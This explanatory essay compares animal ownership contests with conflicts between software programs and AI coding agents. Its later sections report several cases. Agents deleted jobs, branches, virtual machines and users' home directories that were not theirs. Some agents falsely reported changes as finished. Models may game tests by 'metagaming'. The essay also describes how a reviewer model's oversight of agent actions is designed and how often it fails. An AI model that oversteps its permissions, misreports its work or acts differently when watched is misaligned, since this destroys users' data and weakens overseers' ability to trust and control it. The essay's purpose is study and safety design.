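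| 40 seconds | Resumes and saves over B's changes | Still records B | Still acts as the owner |

At 40 seconds both programs act as owners, although the record correctly lists only B. A could check the time before it saves, but it might pause between the check and the save. According to the documentation for etcd, a database that many systems use for locks, a lease alone cannot guarantee exclusive access, partly because it depends on the clocks of both the lock service and the programs.

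### How a resource can reject a stale owner

A fencing token is a number that increases each time the lock service grants the lock. In an example from Hazelcast, a company that makes data-storage software, the first program receives token 1 and passes it to the resource, then pauses for so long that it loses the lock. A second program gets the lock with a higher token and passes that to the resource. When the first program resumes and tries to write, the resource rejects the request because it has already received a higher token.

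The etcd project has a working demonstration in which the user pauses one program, cancels its lease, lets a second program write, and then resumes the first. This produces an error message showing that the first program's lock version no longer matches the current one. The error immediately identifies the first program's claim as out of date, which two butterflies cannot find out by fighting.

The method has a gap because the resource has no record of a new owner until that owner contacts it. If A had resumed at 32 seconds in the timeline, before B had sent its token, the resource would have accepted A's changes. B would have overwritten them three seconds later, because it had read the file before A saved. B can close the gap by sending its token before it reads the file. The method also requires the resource to check tokens, which a device or an outside service may not do.

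With tokens, the latest holder wins, regardless of how long the previous one had the lock or how much work it had done. The speckled wood butterflies in Davies's removal experiment followed the same rule. The resource enforces the lock service's decision even if the service was wrong to treat A as lost.

### Programs that overwrite each other's settings

Some programs conflict without checking who owns the resource. Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines, relies on programs called controllers. A controller repeatedly compares a setting with its intended value and corrects any difference. If two controllers have different intended values for the same setting, each undoes the other's correction.

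Strimzi (2026), a project that makes a controller for the Kafka messaging system, describes a case in which another controller modifies settings that Strimzi's controller manages. Strimzi's controller detects the change and restores its own version, which can lead to a loop of updates, warnings and errors. In Hawk–Dove terms, both controllers play "always escalate" rather than Bourgeois, so neither has a rule that depends on its role, and the conflict is not a role error.

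Overlapping claims are hard to avoid because many programs can write to the same settings. LearnKube's *Server-side apply* (2026) lists command-line tools, deployment tools and automatic scaling among those that may change one application's configuration. A deployment tool might set the number of running copies to three while the scaling program, responding to heavy traffic, sets it to ten.

Kubernetes can record an owner, or "field manager", for each individual setting. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* explains the rules:

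- If a program tries to change a setting that another one manages, Kubernetes rejects the request unless the program forces it.
- If two programs set the same value, they share ownership, and a later change by either counts as a conflict.
- A program that shares a setting can give up its claim by leaving the setting out of its next request.

Shared ownership has no counterpart in the basic contest model.

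A record of ownership prevents fights only if programs abide by it. Kluctl, a deployment tool, will not overwrite a setting it no longer owns unless its user tells it to, according to a post on the official blog (Kubernetes, 2022). This is close to Bourgeois behaviour. But Karis quotes official advice that controllers should "always force conflicts", and forcing a change also takes over ownership of the setting (Kubernetes, 2020). Two controllers that both followed this advice but were set to apply different values would overwrite each other's value indefinitely, and the recorded owner would change each time.

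The advice is reasonable if each setting has only one controller, and the better remedy is to divide the resource so that each setting does. Strimzi adopted field ownership so that its controller would apply only the settings it is responsible for and leave the rest to others.

### Did Wikipedia's bots fight?

The best-known claim that programs fight each other is about Wikipedia, where volunteers run bots that make routine edits. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) counted how often bots undid each other's edits in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times, while each person reverted other people an average of 3 times. In 46 per cent of bot pairs with at least one revert, each bot had reverted the other, compared with 9 per cent of such pairs of people. Tsvetkova and colleagues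 described some of these exchanges as "fights" that lasted for years.

The difference between 105 and 3 is less striking than it looks, because bots make far more edits. As a share of all edits, reverts between bots came to 0.2 per cent and reverts between people to 7.9 per cent. Bots that edited links between languages had made most of the reverts, and Tsvetkova and colleagues thought the conflict had ended by 2013, when Wikipedia began to manage those links centrally.

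Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, disputed that most of the reverts were conflicts. They collected 561,936 reverts between bots from articles in seven language editions up to 2016. In 93.9 per cent of cases, the bot whose edit was undone never reverted the other bot on that page. Half of the reverts came more than 62 days after the original edit.

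Geiger and Halfaker describe a case in which editors renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, adding spaces around the dash in its title and later removing them. After each change, a bot updated an old address so that it led to the new title. The second update restored the earlier text, so it counted as a revert, although both bots were running the same code for the same purpose. They found that such redirects and links between languages accounted for 95.8 per cent of the reverts between bots in articles.

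The two studies seem to conflict, since one found that nearly half of pairs reverted each other and the other found that very few reverts drew a response. They probably differ mainly because Tsvetkova and colleagues combined each pair's reverts across all articles, whereas Geiger and Halfaker counted them page by page. Two bots that repair thousands of links will eventually undo each other's work, even if they never fight over the same page.

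Geiger and Halfaker estimate that at most 4 per cent of the reverts were conflict. The figure falls to about 0.5 per cent when they exclude recognisable routine work and count only reverts made within 180 days, on pages where the same two bots clashed more than once. Both researchers had worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, so they had useful expertise and possibly a stake in the answer, but they published their data and code. Their reanalysis is more convincing than the original interpretation because they checked what the edits did.

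Some of the fights between bots were real. Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematical topics, wrote certain links in a long form, and FrescoBot shortened them, which led to 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012. In July 2016, AnomieBOT and CyberBot II made 41 reverts on a single page in four days, and 396 across 15 pages, because a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references it was supposed to repair.

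The difference in duration is a poor measure of how serious each conflict was. FrescoBot ran only every month or two, so its fight was slow. Both fights ended when people noticed them and a developer fixed the cause. The developers did not disagree in either case. Developers did disagree over which pages Mathbot's lists should link to, and Wikipedia's editors debated the question for two months, writing 17,500 words, before they settled it by moving the disputed kinds of links to separate lists.

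### How far the contest model applies

Split brain and expired leases fit the idea of a role error well. Each program has a rule that would normally prevent a conflict, but the rule fails because one of them has false or outdated information. Update loops and bot fights fit less well, because the programs act as owners without checking whether they are. The two kinds of conflict need different remedies, since better information about ownership helps only when a program is designed to give way to the real owner.

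In both kinds of fight, each round adds to the damage and corrects nothing. A node that loses a round of fencing restarts and reaches the same conclusion. A bot makes the same edit on its next run, no matter how often another bot has undone it.

The models' predictions about how long fights last do not apply to programs, because they depend on natural selection to adjust how long animals persist. A programmer may or may not limit how many times a controller restores a setting, and without a limit the fight lasts until someone intervenes.

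Engineers can also escape bad rules that natural selection cannot, such as a stable convention that leaves animals worse off than ignoring ownership would, because engineers can change every node at once. The designers of wait_for_all did this.

The biggest difference between animals and programs is whom the fight harms. An animal can be injured in its own fight, but 396 reverts did no harm to Wikipedia's bots. When programs fight, users lose the service or the data, and operators spend time on repairs. A more harmful conflict therefore does not make an ordinary program more likely to give way, unless its designer has included a rule for that. Agents built on language models may behave differently, since they can respond to a warning or an error message in ways that nobody programmed in advance.

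## Do AI agents mistake who owns a resource, and does the mistake escalate?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read files, run commands and check the results, continuing until the task seems finished. They may work for hours on a computer that holds their user's files, or on servers they share with people and other agents. As a result, much of what they come across is not theirs to change.

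There is decent evidence that AI agents make mistakes about what they own, but very little on whether two agents that both claim a resource will escalate. These are separate questions, because an agent can make this mistake when no other agent is competing for the resource, and two agents can interfere with each other even if both are right about who owns what.

### Files, jobs and machines that belonged to someone else

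Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. One is an honest mistake, such as when an agent thinks "a branch is its own when it isn't". (A branch is a separate line of changes to a project's code.) The incidents below come from Anthropic and OpenAI. The middle column is partly inference, because the published accounts describe the agents' actions in more detail than their beliefs.

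| Task | What the agent apparently believed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Cancel my job" on a shared cluster | The job with the most similar name was the user's | It tried to delete that job, which could have been someone else's |
| "Clean up old branches" | The request covered branches on the shared server | It issued a command to delete them |
| Delete three named virtual machines | Three other machines were acceptable substitutes | It killed running processes and may have destroyed unsaved work |
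| Various coding tasks that used a temporary directory | The directory it was deleting was the temporary one | It deleted the user's home directory |

The third case is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models released in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of them, could not find the three machines the user had named. It picked three others without asking, killed the processes on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that work on one machine may have been lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

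On closer reading, this looks less like a role error. OpenAI attributes the behavior to the model's tendency to assume an action is allowed unless someone has explicitly prohibited it, and nothing in its summary indicates that the agent mistook the machines for its own. An agent with that tendency could delete another person's work without any false belief about who owns it, much as a Hawk attacks whether or not it thinks it is the owner.

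The home directory deletions fit better. On many computers, a variable called HOME records where a user's personal files are. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who had looked into a handful of reports about GPT-5.6. Most often, the model had tried to redefine HOME to point to a temporary directory, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. The agent presumably meant to remove something it had made. If so, its rule was good, but the name it relied on referred to the user's property.

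These deletions mostly happened when users had given Codex full access to the computer and turned off the sandbox that limits what an agent can reach. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes one such user, who posted a screenshot of the agent running a command that permanently deletes files.

An agent can also destroy something of its own by accident. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini mentions an agent that killed every process with a certain name, including the loop running the agent.

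### How often agents confuse their own work with someone else's

Incident reports can't show how common such mistakes are, since nobody reports the files an agent correctly left alone. OpenAI's tests come closer to measuring this. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes one in which an agent has to undo its own changes after a long task while leaving a simulated user's work intact. It also gives scores for a broader test of whether agents avoid destructive actions.

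| Score (1 is best) | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoided destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Preserved the user's work | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Undid its own changes perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

The low scores in the last two rows come from cases OpenAI chose because they were hard, so agents probably do better in everyday use. The scores also cover whole tasks, each of which involves many separate judgements. If a run succeeds only when all the user's work survives, an agent that classifies each of 20 changes correctly 97 per cent of the time would succeed in only 54 per cent of runs. A score of 0.53 is therefore compatible with a fairly low error rate per change, and is not an estimate of ε or θ in the earlier models. Some failures may not involve ownership, because an agent can correctly identify its own lines and still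 damage the ones next to them.

GPT-5.3-Codex did best in the first row and worst in the other two. A likely reason is how OpenAI trained it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered their user's edits. OpenAI therefore trained the agent with a simulated user that made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent for not reverting them.

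Failures on the broader test fell from 24 to 12 per cent between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. The training may not account for the whole drop, because OpenAI also instructed the agent to ask the user about conflicting edits. Leaving other people's work alone also seems to be a different skill from recognising one's own. An agent can earn the training reward by never undoing anything, which doesn't teach it which edits are its own. OpenAI trained later agents on that problem directly, and GPT-5.4's scores were much higher.

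Progress since then has been uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at avoiding overwrites, and the same on a measure that also requires completing the task. OpenAI had trained it to work without the extra cautionary instructions given to earlier models. In simulations of OpenAI's own coding work, it more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, though OpenAI calls the absolute rate low.

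### A second model as a check

If an agent may be wrong about what it owns, something other than the agent has to check. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model reviews any action with real potential for harm before the agent carries it out. The default rules block changes to shared resources or to jobs the agent didn't create.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these because an agent might persuade the reviewer with a claim such as "this target is definitely agent-owned". This makes particular sense for ownership mistakes, because an agent that believes a branch is its own will give a sincere and convincing reason for deleting it. The reviewer also doesn't see what the agent's commands returned, so it can't tell whether the agent found a job's name in a list or made it up.

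Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It missed about nine (17 per cent), but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It also blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 52 actions involved mistaken ownership, so the test measures how well the reviewer stops overreach in general.

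Asking the user each time is also imperfect, because users approve 93 per cent of requests and tend to stop reading them. By August 2026, auto mode was the default in Claude Code, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026).

### When many agents share one codebase

Carlini had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. An agent claimed a task by creating a text file named after the task. If two agents claimed the same task, the system that stored the shared code accepted the first claim, and the second agent had to choose another task. Neither agent had to judge who was first under this first-come convention.

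The arrangement worked while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was effectively one huge task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler handle most of the kernel in each test and the new compiler handle a random selection of the remaining files, so that different agents ran into different bugs.

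Wilson Lin ran a larger experiment at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in agents. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes three attempts at coordination:

1. All agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. They held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Some tried to take a lock they already held. Others changed the file without taking the lock at all.
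2. Lin replaced the lock with a rule that an agent's change would fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes.
3. Some agents became planners that created tasks, and others became workers that carried them out. Hundreds of workers could then add code to the same branch with few conflicts.

Two of the failures in the first attempt can be described in terms of roles. An agent that tries to take a lock it already holds is an owner acting as an intruder. An agent that writes without the lock is acting as an owner, whether or not it believes it is one. Neither failure led to anything like a fight, and most of the loss was time spent waiting. Lin later removed an agent whose job was to resolve conflicts, because it held up the work and the workers could resolve them themselves.

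These accounts are useful but informal, because neither compares the same tasks under different arrangements. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test with 652 tasks based on 12 real software libraries. In each task, two agents each have one feature to add to the same code. The features are compatible but usually require changes in overlapping places. Each agent works in its own copy of the code, can message the other at any time and may take up to 100 actions. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and test both features.

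Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only 25 per cent of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent given both features. Those are 2025 models, and later agents can do far better with a good division of labour, as the workers in Lin's last arrangement did. But the comparison between one agent and two is still informative, because the model and the total workload were the same.

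On a subset of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four. Some decline is inevitable if every agent's feature must work. But if each agent independently succeeded as often as in the pairs, the rate would be about 57 per cent with three agents and 47 per cent with four. The actual rates were lower, so the extra agents seem to have made each other's work harder.

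Messages between agents significantly reduced clashes between their edits for most models, but had no significant effect on whether both features worked. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write code based on incompatible assumptions. Clashes occurred in 29.4 per cent of cases when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5 per cent otherwise. The researchers did not assign some agents to plan first, so other differences between the runs may explain part of that gap.

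Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why they failed. In 21, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In 16, an agent broke a promise, for example by reporting a change as finished when the code was missing. In the other 13, the agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving questions unanswered.

The 21 cases come closest in these studies to a contest between two owners, since both agents acted as though the same piece of code was theirs to write. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may contribute by teaching models to distrust claims they can't verify. Here, each agent worked in a copy that the other could not open. A hartebeest can compare a rival's smell with the scent marks on the ground, but these agents had nothing to check a claim against. In a few successful runs, the agents divided a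 file by exact line numbers, which left little room for misunderstanding.

### Damage without retaliation

In these three accounts, agents overwrite each other's work, duplicate it or wait for a lock. None of the accounts describes retaliation, where an agent acts against another because of what the other did, for instance by locking it out or deleting its unrelated work.

This is weaker evidence that agents are peaceful than it might seem. In CooperBench, neither agent could touch the other's copy, so they could not keep undoing and restoring each other's changes while they worked. Carlini's and Lin's agents shared code, but each group worked on a single project, and no agent had anything to gain if another failed. Neither Carlini nor Lin reports looking for retaliation, and a restored file looks the same whether the agent was retaliating or finishing its task.

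*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 survey, treats miscoordination, conflict and collusion as three separate ways for groups of agents to fail. Coding agents that overwrite each other's work while serving the same user are miscoordinating. Two agents that work for rival companies and both claim the last free server would be in conflict, and better communication might not be enough to stop it.

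The survey also discusses seven risk factors, including information asymmetries and problems of commitment and trust, which both bear directly on ownership. Two agents with different records can each have good grounds for a claim, and an agent can't rely much on another's promise to give way if it can't check that the promise was kept. The broken promises in CooperBench show that commitments can fail even when agents share a goal.

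### Language models in contest games

Unlike the coding studies, games can put language models in real opposition to each other. Several researchers have used Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each decides whether to swerve. It has essentially the same structure as Hawk–Dove, with driving straight as escalation and a crash as the fight that harms both sides.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes an ordinary version of Chicken and one with a larger penalty for crashing. It also includes a game in which two players each demand a share of 100 tokens and both get nothing if their demands total more than 100. The players' claims can conflict, but neither player has any reason to think it already owns the tokens. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) also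 proposes Chicken as a test, along with a war of attrition in which each player repeatedly chooses whether to continue or surrender.

Games in which no player owns the resource can show how readily a model escalates when no convention is available, but not whether it follows an ownership convention, let alone what it does when it misreads its role.

The most informative results come from the security dilemma, a game in which neither side can be sure the other won't attack, so each may strike first to be safe. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a repeated version. Having more than two players raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. Every observed game with a known end led to conflict. Standard theory predicts this, because players have no reason to keep the peace in the last round, which removes the reason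 to keep it in the round before, and so on back to the start.

Communication reduced the number of wars in which both sides struck first, and most of the remaining wars were started by only one side. If the same held for ownership, messages between two agents that each believe they own a resource might prevent some fights in which both escalate, but might still leave cases where one agent simply takes the resource. But the players in this game attacked because they feared an attack, not because they believed they owned something. The models also differed greatly in how readily they attacked before any of these changes, so a result from one model may not apply to another.

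No published study appears to vary what language-model agents believe about ownership and then measure whether they escalate. Researchers could easily do this in Chicken by telling just one player, or each player, that it had arrived first. They could follow Fabbri and colleagues' experiment with people, in which some players earned the tokens before the contest.

### When would training reward persistence?

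Like simpler programs, an AI agent is not harmed by the damage it does. Any penalty has to come from training, so whether the agent learns to persist or to check who owns the resource depends partly on what its developer rewards.

As an illustration, suppose an agent earns V for finishing a task and loses L if it damages something that isn't its own. The resource it is about to change belongs to someone else with probability d. Checking first always gives the right answer but reduces the agent's reward by k, through lost time or a lower score for asking an unnecessary question. The example assumes that training pushes agents towards whatever earns the most reward.

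If the agent can finish the task some other way when the resource isn't its own, acting at once earns V − dL on average and checking earns V − k. Checking is better when

dL > k.

If the agent has to give up the task when the resource isn't its own, checking earns only (1 − d)V − k. It is then better when

d(L − V) > k.

With V = 10, k = 0.5 and a one-in-ten chance that the resource belongs to someone else, the penalty must be above 5 in the first case and above 15 in the second. The second condition resembles the one for Bourgeois in Hawk–Dove, where giving way is the better choice only if C exceeds V. So training should produce careful agents more easily when there is another way to finish the job.

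If a training task scores only whether the code works, L is zero, and the agent never gains by checking, however doubtful its claim is. OpenAI's simulated user changes this by rewarding agents that leave conflicting edits alone. This teaches the agent to give way to the user even in a file the agent created, so the rule is not Bourgeois, which depends on who was there first.

That is a sensible rule between an agent and its user, but it may not work between two agents. If both treat unfamiliar edits as a user's, both may hold back and leave the task undone, like two animals that each think they are the intruder. If each recognises the other as another program, the training may not affect them at all. Parker and Rubenstein showed that a reserve strategy can drift if a population never uses it. Something similar could be true of agents, because if two-owner contests rarely occur in training,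 training has little influence on how agents behave in them. Codex's tendency to attempt destructive actions when it met a user's edits may be behaviour that nobody had trained for or against.

How people deploy an agent also matters. OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol overreaches partly because it is more persistent at the highest reasoning effort levels, and has seen stronger effects when the instructions stress persistence. Carlini's agents ran in a loop that started a new session whenever one ended. Each session began with no memory of earlier ones, so an agent could learn what it or its predecessors had claimed only from written records. Agents doing long-running work can therefore be under strong pressure to continue while knowing little about who owns what.

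A developer can also limit persistence directly. In auto mode, the reviewer's refusal comes with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and turns to the user. Unlike a fixed limit in a war of attrition between animals, this limit can last because the agent doesn't control it. Anthropic doesn't report how much difference the limit makes.

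The butterfly analogy is weakest in explaining how contests end. Two butterflies can't ask anyone which of them is the owner, but an agent can consult a record, a user or the other agent. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped deleting things when its user objected, whereas no number of reverts would have stopped the Wikipedia bots. But that was a single case, and the agent was supposed to obey the person who objected. An objection from another agent that claimed the same resource might have less effect.

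### An experiment on agents that both believe they are the owner

It should be much easier to test mistaken ownership in agents than in butterflies, because a researcher can change what an agent believes by editing a line in its records. Two copies of the same model could each receive a task that requires a different configuration of one test server. The tasks would be equally valuable in every group, and only the records would differ:

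| Group | Agent A's records | Agent B's records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear ownership | A set up the server | A set up the server |
| Two owners | A set up the server | B set up the server |
| No information | No mention of who set it up | No mention of who set it up |

In half the runs of each group, the agents could also look up the owner in a reliable register, though nobody would tell them to. The researcher would note whether each agent checked the register, whether it changed the server, and whether it restored its own settings after the other agent replaced them. Repeated restoring would count as persistence, and stronger measures, such as changing the password or killing the other agent's processes, would count as escalation.

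If mistaken ownership causes escalation, escalation should be most common in the group with two owners and should fall when agents consult the register. If agents escalate simply because they want to finish their tasks, escalation should be about equally common in all three groups. The group without information matters because two agents may clash only because neither has a cue to leave.

To detect retaliation, the researcher could replace one agent with a simple script that resets the server at the same moments. An agent that acts only to restore its settings should respond to the script as it would to another agent. If it also damages the other side's unrelated files only when it knows that another agent is responsible for the resets, retaliation becomes the more likely explanation.

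Detecting an increase in escalation from 10 to 20 per cent of runs would take about 200 pairs per group, which is routine with software but would be impractical with wild butterflies. A greater difficulty is that a model may notice it is being tested. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a grader or monitor will judge the model, and an agent that does this might give way more readily than it would in real use. Realistic tasks in a real codebase would reduce this problem. The researcher should also test several models, because models differed so much in the security dilemma.
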